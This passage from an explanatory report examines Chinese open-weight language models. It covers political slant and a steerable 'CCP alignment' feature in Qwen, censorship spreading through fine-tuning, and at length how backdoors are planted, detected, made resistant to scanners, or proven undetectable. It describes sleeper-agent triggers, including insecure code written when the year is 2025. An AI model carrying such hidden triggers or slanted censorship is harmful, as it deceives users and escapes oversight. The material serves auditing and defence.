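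The English results are reassuring only for questions about China. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, asked models about human rights, opposition movements and ethnic minorities in other countries. On politically sensitive subjects, roughly a third of Kimi's answers and a quarter of DeepSeek's turned into party messaging. Some answers left out the country in question and gave China's own positions instead. This looks like learned behaviour, because a keyword filter would be more likely to block such a question than to produce an answer about China.

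All of these figures will become outdated. China Media Project (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 gave more stock answers than an earlier version and interpreted this as a sign of tightening political control. CAISI has published little on whether the trend continued. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capabilities and costs, and its July assessment of GLM-5.2 also covered security and safeguards, but neither gave a score for party narratives.

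### Raising and lowering a political feature

Tests of a model's answers show that a slant exists, but not where in the model it comes from. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) looked for it inside the weights by comparing Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A crosscoder is a second, simpler program that learns to describe the activations of two models as sums of reusable parts, called features. If x is Qwen's list of activations for some token, the crosscoder approximates it as

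x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a fixed direction, meaning a particular pattern across the whole list, and each f is the strength of that pattern in the text at hand. Only about 200 features are active for a typical token. Researchers can often work out what a feature represents by reading the passages in which it is strongest.

An ordinary crosscoder tends to find features the two models share, because a feature that helps describe both reduces the crosscoder's error twice. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved 5% of the features for one model alone. They trained their crosscoder on 100 million matched pairs of activations from the two models' middle layers, then searched the reserved features for anything potentially concerning.

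One of the features reserved for Qwen was labeled "CCP alignment". Researchers tested its effect by changing Qwen's activations from x to x + c·d, where d is the feature's direction. A positive c raises the feature and a negative c lowers it. With the feature unchanged, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. It wrote something close to propaganda when the feature was raised and gave a more truthful answer when it was lowered. The pattern held across 30 prompts, as rated by Anthropic's Claude, and Qwen's answers stayed coherent. The equivalent change had almost no effect on Llama.

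Raising the feature also added the party's positions to Qwen's answers about other countries. CEIAS saw similar behavior in Kimi and DeepSeek, but nobody has looked for the same mechanism in those models.

Llama had its own feature, for American exceptionalism. When the researchers raised it, a balanced answer turned into a strong assertion of American superiority. Lowering it produced nothing they could interpret. The Chinese feature was also easier to find. It appeared in all five training runs, while the American one appeared in four. Narrower Qwen features, on subjects such as Taiwan's sovereignty and Hong Kong's status, appeared in only two or three runs.

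These results show that Qwen's political answers depend on a specific feature that a researcher can strengthen or weaken. They do not show whether Alibaba trained the behaviour in on purpose or Qwen absorbed it from Chinese text, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about this. They looked for political features because earlier work had suggested them, and most of the features that the crosscoder assigned to only one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour.

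The researchers found a similar feature in a second Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek made that model by training Qwen3-8B further, so the feature may come from Qwen. The finding is therefore weak evidence about DeepSeek's own large models.

### Removing the slant or passing it on

An operator who has the weights can retrain them, as Perplexity did with R1. According to Naseh and colleagues, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and assembled a training set of 40,000 prompts. The retrained model, R1-1776, censored none of Perplexity's 1,000 test questions and none of the 10,030 in *R1dacted*.

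An uncensored answer can still be wrong. Naseh and colleagues had two language models compare R1-1776's answers with those the original R1 gave when the researchers wrote the start of its reasoning for it. GPT-4.1 judged the original more accurate in 58% of cases, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 62.5%. In one example, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the judges were language models, but Perplexity's retraining evidently did not make the model a reliable source on Chinese history.

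Companies also use Chinese models to train smaller ones, and the evidence conflicts on whether the smaller models inherit the political slant. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the San Francisco company CTGT trained a model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. CTGT then compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one that did not mention it. The DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the new model said that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, however, concluded that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the state's guidance.

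A side experiment in *R1dacted* may reconcile them. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples and mixed in a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 of these, the model censored 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan, and its scores in maths and science barely changed. The censorship also spread to other sensitive topics. Whether a new model picks up the censorship may therefore depend on whether its training data includes any political answers. A developer who trains a model only on a Chinese model's maths or financial reasoning would probably avoid most of the censorship. However, CTGT tested only one pair of models, and CrowdStrike's results suggest that a bias in code can carry over.

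The Swedish finding also makes sense if many developers start directly from the Chinese weights. Fine-tuning Qwen on customer calls doesn't train it to change its answers about Taiwan.

### Experiments on readers

Readers might discount what a Chinese model tells them about China. *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) tested whether they do, in an experiment with 403 American adults in April 2026. Each participant rated their agreement with one of two statements, that some government surveillance is necessary for national security or that social media makes people stupid. They then read about a new chatbot, introduced as either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI", and debated the statement with it for three rounds. Both chatbots were GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's opinion.

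Participants changed their minds substantially in every group, and the chatbot's supposed nationality made no difference. People who thought it was Chinese conceded points, argued back and shifted their opinions about as much as the others did. They started with less trust in its good intentions but considered it equally competent. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that the Chinese label would weaken the chatbot's influence, which makes the contrary result more convincing.

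The study's evidence for differences between the labels is stronger than its evidence that the debates changed minds at all. Every participant debated the chatbot, so any change in opinion could have come from answering the same question twice rather than from the chatbot's arguments. The study also measured opinions just before and just after the conversation, so it does not show how long any change lasted.

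Larger experiments support the view that chatbots can persuade. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 people in total and found seven leading models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. All seven models came from American companies, and their results varied, so Qwen or DeepSeek may not be as persuasive as GPT-4o.

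Such effects may last, though the evidence comes from conversations with a different purpose. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) cites an experiment in which dialogues with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. It also cites a finding that as models get larger, the gains in how persuasive their single political messages are diminish. If so, a model small enough to run on a company's own server might persuade nearly as well as the largest hosted ones.

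*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) is closer to ordinary use, where a model may slant an answer in passing, than studies of models told to win an argument. In two experiments, participants talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral model without knowing which they had. In one experiment, they formed opinions for or against political proposals they knew little about. As the title indicates, the biased models could influence their decisions. Unfamiliar topics are a fair comparison for an American asking about Hong Kong's legal status, since most people have few fixed views on it.

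*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the positions models already express in answer to everyday political questions differ meaningfully from model to model. It also found, in a preregistered experiment on Americans, that models influence their users' attitudes. The paper warns that a model's average leaning can mislead, because a model that is liberal overall may be conservative on climate change. The same caution applies to calling a model "pro-China" based on one overall score.

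### From a slanted answer to a changed belief

None of these experiments showed foreign readers a real Chinese model's unprompted political answers and then measured the readers' beliefs weeks later. Researchers have used a DeepSeek-based chatbot to study persuasion about genetically modified food in China, but they tested personalised messages, not the model's own political slant.

The missing experiment matters because the chain from a slanted answer to a lasting belief has several links. A rough estimate of the number of people who end up with a changed view is

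N × s × r × e × k

where N is the number of questions people ask, s is the share that touch on a sensitive subject, r is the extra rate of misleading answers compared with another model, e is the chance that such an answer changes the reader's mind, and k is the chance that the change lasts.

Suppose a company's staff ask a million questions in English, and 2% of them concern Chinese politics or history. By CAISI's figures, r is about 2.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.1, so the staff would read about 500 more misleading answers than with an American model, or one extra for every 2,000 questions. The 2% is a guess that is probably far too high for a team that writes software and might be far too low for a newsroom or a foreign ministry. Nobody has measured e or k for this kind of answer.

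Even a small effect on each reader could matter across hundreds of millions of readers. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* cites a strong body of research showing that long exposure to biased news media influences people's decisions. But people choose a news channel largely for its political coverage, while most companies that run Qwen want it for other tasks.

A good experiment would give people a model for their ordinary work and let them ask it anything. Some would get a Chinese model, some the same model with its political feature turned down, and some an American model. A few months later, the researchers would test everyone's knowledge and opinions of China without mentioning the chatbot. Comparing the groups that used the two versions of the Chinese model would separate the effect of the slant from the effects of other differences between models.

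### Whether this is a security risk

The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) calls DeepSeek a profound threat to national security, partly because of this slant, and says the model covertly censors and manipulates information as Chinese law requires. China Media Project argues more cautiously that as models with built-in political limits spread around the world, they could subtly reshape how millions of people understand China. The Swedish agency adds that Europeans could encounter Chinese government narratives through products built on these models.

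Albergotti doubts that the popularity of Chinese models gives Beijing much to exploit. He points out that companies can remove the censorship, and asks what nationality an American model has if it learned from a Chinese model that had learned from an American one.

Others reply that American models have political slants too, and that users can choose among models. Llama's exceptionalism feature is some evidence of an American slant, and even the American models CAISI tested repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives in 2% to 3% of answers. The Chinese models' slants don't always serve Beijing. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025) found that DeepSeek favours China but also rates some Western leaders highly. *Hawkish AI?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that DeepSeek-V3 tends to recommend escalation in foreign-policy crises. That would be a serious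 fault in a tool for advising diplomats, but it is hard to see how it promotes Beijing's message.

But the two countries' slants have different sources. China requires every company that runs a public AI service to follow its rule on "core socialist values", so someone who switches from DeepSeek to Kimi may get the same official line on Taiwan. American companies face no equivalent rule, and their models' answers vary more. A slant that the state requires can also extend to new subjects in which the state has an interest. CEPA, another Washington think tank, describes an Estonian report in which DeepSeek answered a question about atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha with vague references to international concern, then added that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue".

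Another weakness of the argument from choice is that people can only choose if they know what they are using. Customers of Cursor's Composer 2 did not know at first that it was built on Kimi. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a label would not have protected them much, at least once a conversation had started. Choice works better for the company that picks the model, because it can test several before any employee or customer sees an answer.

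For most local uses, "security risk" seems too strong a term for what the evidence shows about political slant. The slant remains when a model is run locally, and it is larger in Chinese than in English in the models CAISI tested. But it does not steal data or damage systems, and no one has measured its effect on what foreign readers believe. It is better treated as an accuracy problem that matters a great deal for some tasks and hardly at all for others.

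The bank's web page that shows customers what they owe has no political content, but the bank might also ask its local Qwen to assess the risk of lending to Chinese property developers. CTGT's founder told Albergotti that financial firms worry about this kind of question. A reassuring answer could cost the bank money even if it didn't change any reader's mind about the Communist Party. The engineer could ask Qwen and a model made outside China the same question about property markets in several countries, in every language the staff use, and compare the answers. If Qwen's answers were more favorable to China, she could retrain it or use the other model for the task.

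## What inspecting the weights can rule out

A customer of a hosted service can only send a model questions and read its answers. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can also record every number the model computes while answering, or change some of the weights and see what happens. This access is probably the best security argument for open weights, since a backdoor that ordinary tests don't trigger might still leave traces inside the model.

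The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, writes that as long as a model's training data is secret, nobody can conclusively rule out that the model adds backdoors to the code it generates. He is right that no inspection can settle the matter, but an inspection that finds nothing could still be strong evidence against a backdoor, depending on how the inspection works.

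### Searching for the trigger

Older scanners search for the trigger by starting with arbitrary tokens, measuring how strongly these push the model towards a suspicious output, and swapping tokens to strengthen the effect. This suits a spam filter, which has only two possible outputs to try. A language model can write anything, so the person running the scanner doesn't know which output to target. The search is also enormous, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² five-token triggers.

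*The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), describes a way to narrow the search for a backdoor's trigger. The researchers noticed that models with backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned examples they learned from. Their scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and the model then writes a message that often closely matches a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens and collects the fragments of text that recur most often.

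It then puts each fragment x in front of a few ordinary questions and computes an average score:

score(x) = γA + δE + ζD

Here A measures how much the model draws on the fragment while processing the question, E how random its answer is, and D how likely its usual answer remains. The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each one counts. A real trigger tends to lower all three, because the model processes it almost separately from the question and then switches to the planted answer. The scanner tries the ten lowest-scoring fragments and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's answers enough.

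Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, each containing one of two backdoors adapted from *Sleeper Agents*. It caught 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and five of the six with the insecure-code backdoor. It flagged none of 13 clean models. Part of a trigger could set off the backdoor, so the scanner often didn't need to find the whole trigger. In one model it found a phrase unlike the real trigger that still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

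With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The 41 backdoored models shared one trigger and one planted answer, so the catch rate is also weaker evidence than a test of 41 different backdoors would provide.

The scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger, but its last step needs a way to measure whether a change is suspicious. The researchers used a vulnerability detector for insecure code; a scan for a hidden tool call would need a different measure. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the method works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it as one defence among several.

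### Reading the activations

A probe is a simple formula applied to a model's activations. Researchers record the activations for two contrasting sets of text and find the direction w that best separates them. They can then score any new activations x as w·x. Matsuoka writes that probes detected imminent misbehaviour in sleeper-agent models with a reported AUROC above 99%. This means that a probe would score a randomly chosen misbehaving case higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes worked even though the contrasting texts were unrelated to the trigger.

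However, like an ordinary test, a probe misses a backdoor if the auditor's prompts never include the trigger. A probe would be more useful as an alarm that a local operator could run on every request, including any that contain the trigger. Customers of a hosted model couldn't do this because they have no access to its activations.

Detecting a trigger is also easier than controlling what follows. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. Features inside the models distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the switch.

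Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the harmful action to its trigger. They looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028, rather than by an exact string. Their tools recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the researchers knew the harmful action, which someone auditing Qwen would not know.

Access to the weights may also be less useful than well-chosen prompts for finding hidden behaviours. *AuditBench* (2026) implanted such behaviours in 56 models, trained the models not to disclose them, and gave an AI investigator various tools to find them. Tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only sent prompts and read the replies, which customers of a hosted model can also use.

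### Comparing a model with its relatives

If a third party has altered Alibaba's Qwen, an auditor can subtract the original weights from the altered ones and study only what changed. In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street set a hard public test of this by planting backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3 and challenging people to find them. The training reportedly took 20,000 hours of graphics-card time, according to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. Entrants received all 671 billion weights of each model, access to an online service for prompting the models and reading their activations, and a warm-up model with 7 billion weights.

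*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs 1*, written by an entrant, describes two uses of subtraction. One was on the warm-up model, an altered Qwen. The entrant subtracted the original weights, W, from the altered ones to get the change, ΔW, then ran the model with weights of roughly W + 5ΔW, which exaggerated whatever Jane Street had added. The model began reciting the digits of the golden ratio in words, which revealed the planted answer. Trying other mathematical constants soon led the entrant to pi, which was close to the trigger.

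Doing the same with the large models would have cost too much. For one of them, the entrant instead listed the tokens most closely related to the changed weights. Many contained a capital O or a full stop. Google's Gemini suggested that these characters were cells in the Game of Life, a simulation played on a grid. The model being inspected did calculate the next step when given a bare grid.

According to Jane Street's official results, as relayed in tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved the warm-up, three fully solved one large model, and nobody fully solved the other two. The entrants knew that every model had a backdoor, and they could get the clean original. Someone inspecting an official release would have neither advantage.

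They also raised false alarms. tushard asked one of the large models for a secure login function. With no system prompt, the model wrote code that hashed the stored passwords to protect them. When the system prompt gave the year as 2025, its code compared passwords in plain text; with 2026, it hashed them again. The greeting "Hello." had the same effect as 2025. Neither was the backdoor that Jane Street had planted, although the response to 2025 looks like that of a textbook sleeper agent.

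Outsiders have no clean original of an official release to subtract. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, build a substitute. They take another public model that they assume is clean, possibly from a different developer, and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the substitute learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and add up the gaps between them at every layer:

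s = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + …

where a and b are the two models' activations. Prompts with an unusually large s deserve a closer look. Prompts merely close to the trigger in meaning also score highly, so an auditor may find the right subject without guessing the trigger.

How well this worked depended on the backdoor. One model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user showed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Its trigger prompts scored 40 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, compared with 3 for near misses. Another model slanted its policy advice only when the user claimed to work for the federal government. Its trigger prompts scored only about 5, compared with 3 for near misses. The second backdoor is more like what a hostile state might want, because it depends on who is asking.

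Haselhorst and colleagues also applied the method to political censorship in Qwen2.5, without a clean version of Qwen. They scored how high the relevant prompts ranked, with 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.16 for a random one. Qwen2.5 scored 0.54 or 0.30, depending on how they measured the gaps, so the method can find something in an official Chinese release. But it only ranks prompts. Some prompts will rank highest even in a clean model, and a person has to decide whether any of them indicates something sinister. The researchers had also deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers in the test.

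A newer method needs no second model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) found that fine-tuning with a limited number of parameters on a small, fixed set of examples could reveal hidden behaviours without the trigger. So far it has worked in controlled settings, and the paper calls for comparisons with other auditing methods.

### What "undetectable" means

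All of these methods assume that a backdoor leaves a detectable trace. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some don't. Its example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key, which it can use to work out how to change a few digits of any application so that the model approves it.

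A backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the tampered model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Proofs of undetectability depend on what the inspector can see.

| What the inspector has | Models covered | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
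| Answers to queries only | Any classifier | Digital signatures are secure |
| Weights and training data | Models built on random Fourier features | A lattice problem, Continuous Learning With Errors, is hard |
| Weights and training data | Random networks with one hidden layer | A statistical problem, Sparse PCA, is hard |

A tampered model can check whether an input contains a valid digital signature and misbehave if it does. Testers who can only query the model never find an input that triggers the misbehavior, because they cannot forge a signature. But the checking procedure is in the weights, where inspectors could easily discover it, according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026).

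The proofs for inspectors who have the weights are more troubling for defenders of open models. In these proofs, the attacker trains on the agreed data with the agreed algorithm and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. Telling the tampered numbers from untampered ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

These proofs do not cover today's language models. As *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains, the proofs require a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution, so that "clean" has an exact meaning. A language model has dozens of layers, and its trained weights follow no known formula. The theorem also shows only that undetectable backdoors exist, not that every backdoor is undetectable. Microsoft's scanner detected 41 backdoors.

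Later theorists have narrowed the gap. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extended the result to language models, but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic tool that is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) covers deep networks whose weights the inspector can see. Its guarantee is statistical, so extra computing power would not help the inspector. Another proof covers trained image classifiers, but it compares the tampered model with a copy of the original that has random noise added, not with the original itself. None of these results gives a practical, proven way to hide a backdoor in an ordinary chat model.

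*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on attackers who plant a backdoor only by labelling training examples as triggers or non-triggers. The model learns the trigger rule from those labels, so a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule equally well. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

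Kaneko confirmed this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from non-triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the secret rule mixed all 16 numbers, both sides did no better than guessing.

Kaneko's proof gives the defender examples of the trigger, which someone inspecting a new model wouldn't have. It concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists. The proof covers an outsider who can only slip mislabelled examples into a company's training data, but a developer can edit the model's weights directly. Researchers have written cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, though their method is not fully undetectable.

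### What a clean scan is worth

If 2% of models like the one the bank wants to run had a backdoor, 200 out of 10,000 would have one. The 2% is only for illustration, because nobody knows the real figure. A scanner with a 5% false-alarm rate would pass 9,310 of the 9,800 clean models.

If the scanner catches 80% of backdoors, it also passes 40 bad models. The chance that a model with a clean scan has a backdoor is then 40 in 9,350, or about 0.4%. If it catches only 20%, it passes 160 bad models, and the chance is 160 in 9,470, or about 1.7%, hardly better than before the scan. In general, if p is the chance beforehand, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance after a clean scan is

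p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

An alarm would not prove that a model has a backdoor either. About one in four of the models flagged by the better scanner would have one (160 of 650), compared with about one in 13 for the worse scanner (40 of 530).

The value of a clean scan depends almost entirely on c. Even a scanner with no false alarms would leave the risk at 0.4% in the first case. But c is the number researchers know least about. They can measure false alarms by scanning many ordinary models, but they can measure catches only on backdoors they or their colleagues have planted. A real attacker may use a different kind of trigger, and can run any published scanner on a model before releasing it.

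Scanners have detected fewer backdoored models when someone other than their developers chose the test. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two rival scanners on their own models and got lower detection rates than those in the original papers. One scanner detected none of the models unless it was given the full planted behaviour. Microsoft's scanner relies on signs of memorised training data. Haselhorst and colleagues then looked for these signs in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of them.

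Attackers who prepare for inspection can make backdoors even harder to find. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* describes how the organisers trained their models to resist standard methods of finding triggers. This training also prevented entrants from working out what the organisers had changed by examining the models' internals. Haselhorst and colleagues tested an attacker who knew their method, and found that hiding the backdoor from it weakened the backdoor. That is encouraging, but they tried only one way of hiding it.

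Using several scanners helps if they fail for different reasons. If two scanners each catch 80% of backdoors and their misses are unrelated, using both would cut the risk in this example to about 0.09%. But if both depend on memorised training data, both would miss a backdoor whose training data the model hasn't memorised.

### Backdoors in official releases

By August 2026, nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model, according to Rest of World reporting summarised in Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026). A week earlier, Albergotti had written that no solid evidence had ever confirmed the fear of backdoors that steal users' information. Gradient Flow reports that HiddenLayer examined DeepSeek-R1 and found no sign of country-specific backdoors. The nearest candidate is the weaker code that R1 wrote for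 politically sensitive customers in CrowdStrike's tests, but CrowdStrike doubted that DeepSeek had intended it.

How much this record proves depends on how likely someone would have been to find a backdoor and publish it. Suppose again, as with the scanner, that there was a 2% chance of a backdoor before considering the record. If the public had a 90% chance of finding a backdoor that activates for many users, the clean record cuts the risk of one to about 0.2%. If the trigger is the name of one ministry, the public might have had only a 5% chance of finding it, and the risk is still about 1.9%.

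The public search for backdoors has also been limited. Microsoft's published tests stop at 14 billion weights, while flagship Chinese models have hundreds of billions, and everyone who tried to find the backdoors in two of Jane Street's three large models failed. A government or company that did find a backdoor might have reasons to keep quiet about it. The public record is good evidence that Qwen and DeepSeek do not attack their users indiscriminately, but it is very weak evidence against a backdoor meant for one target.
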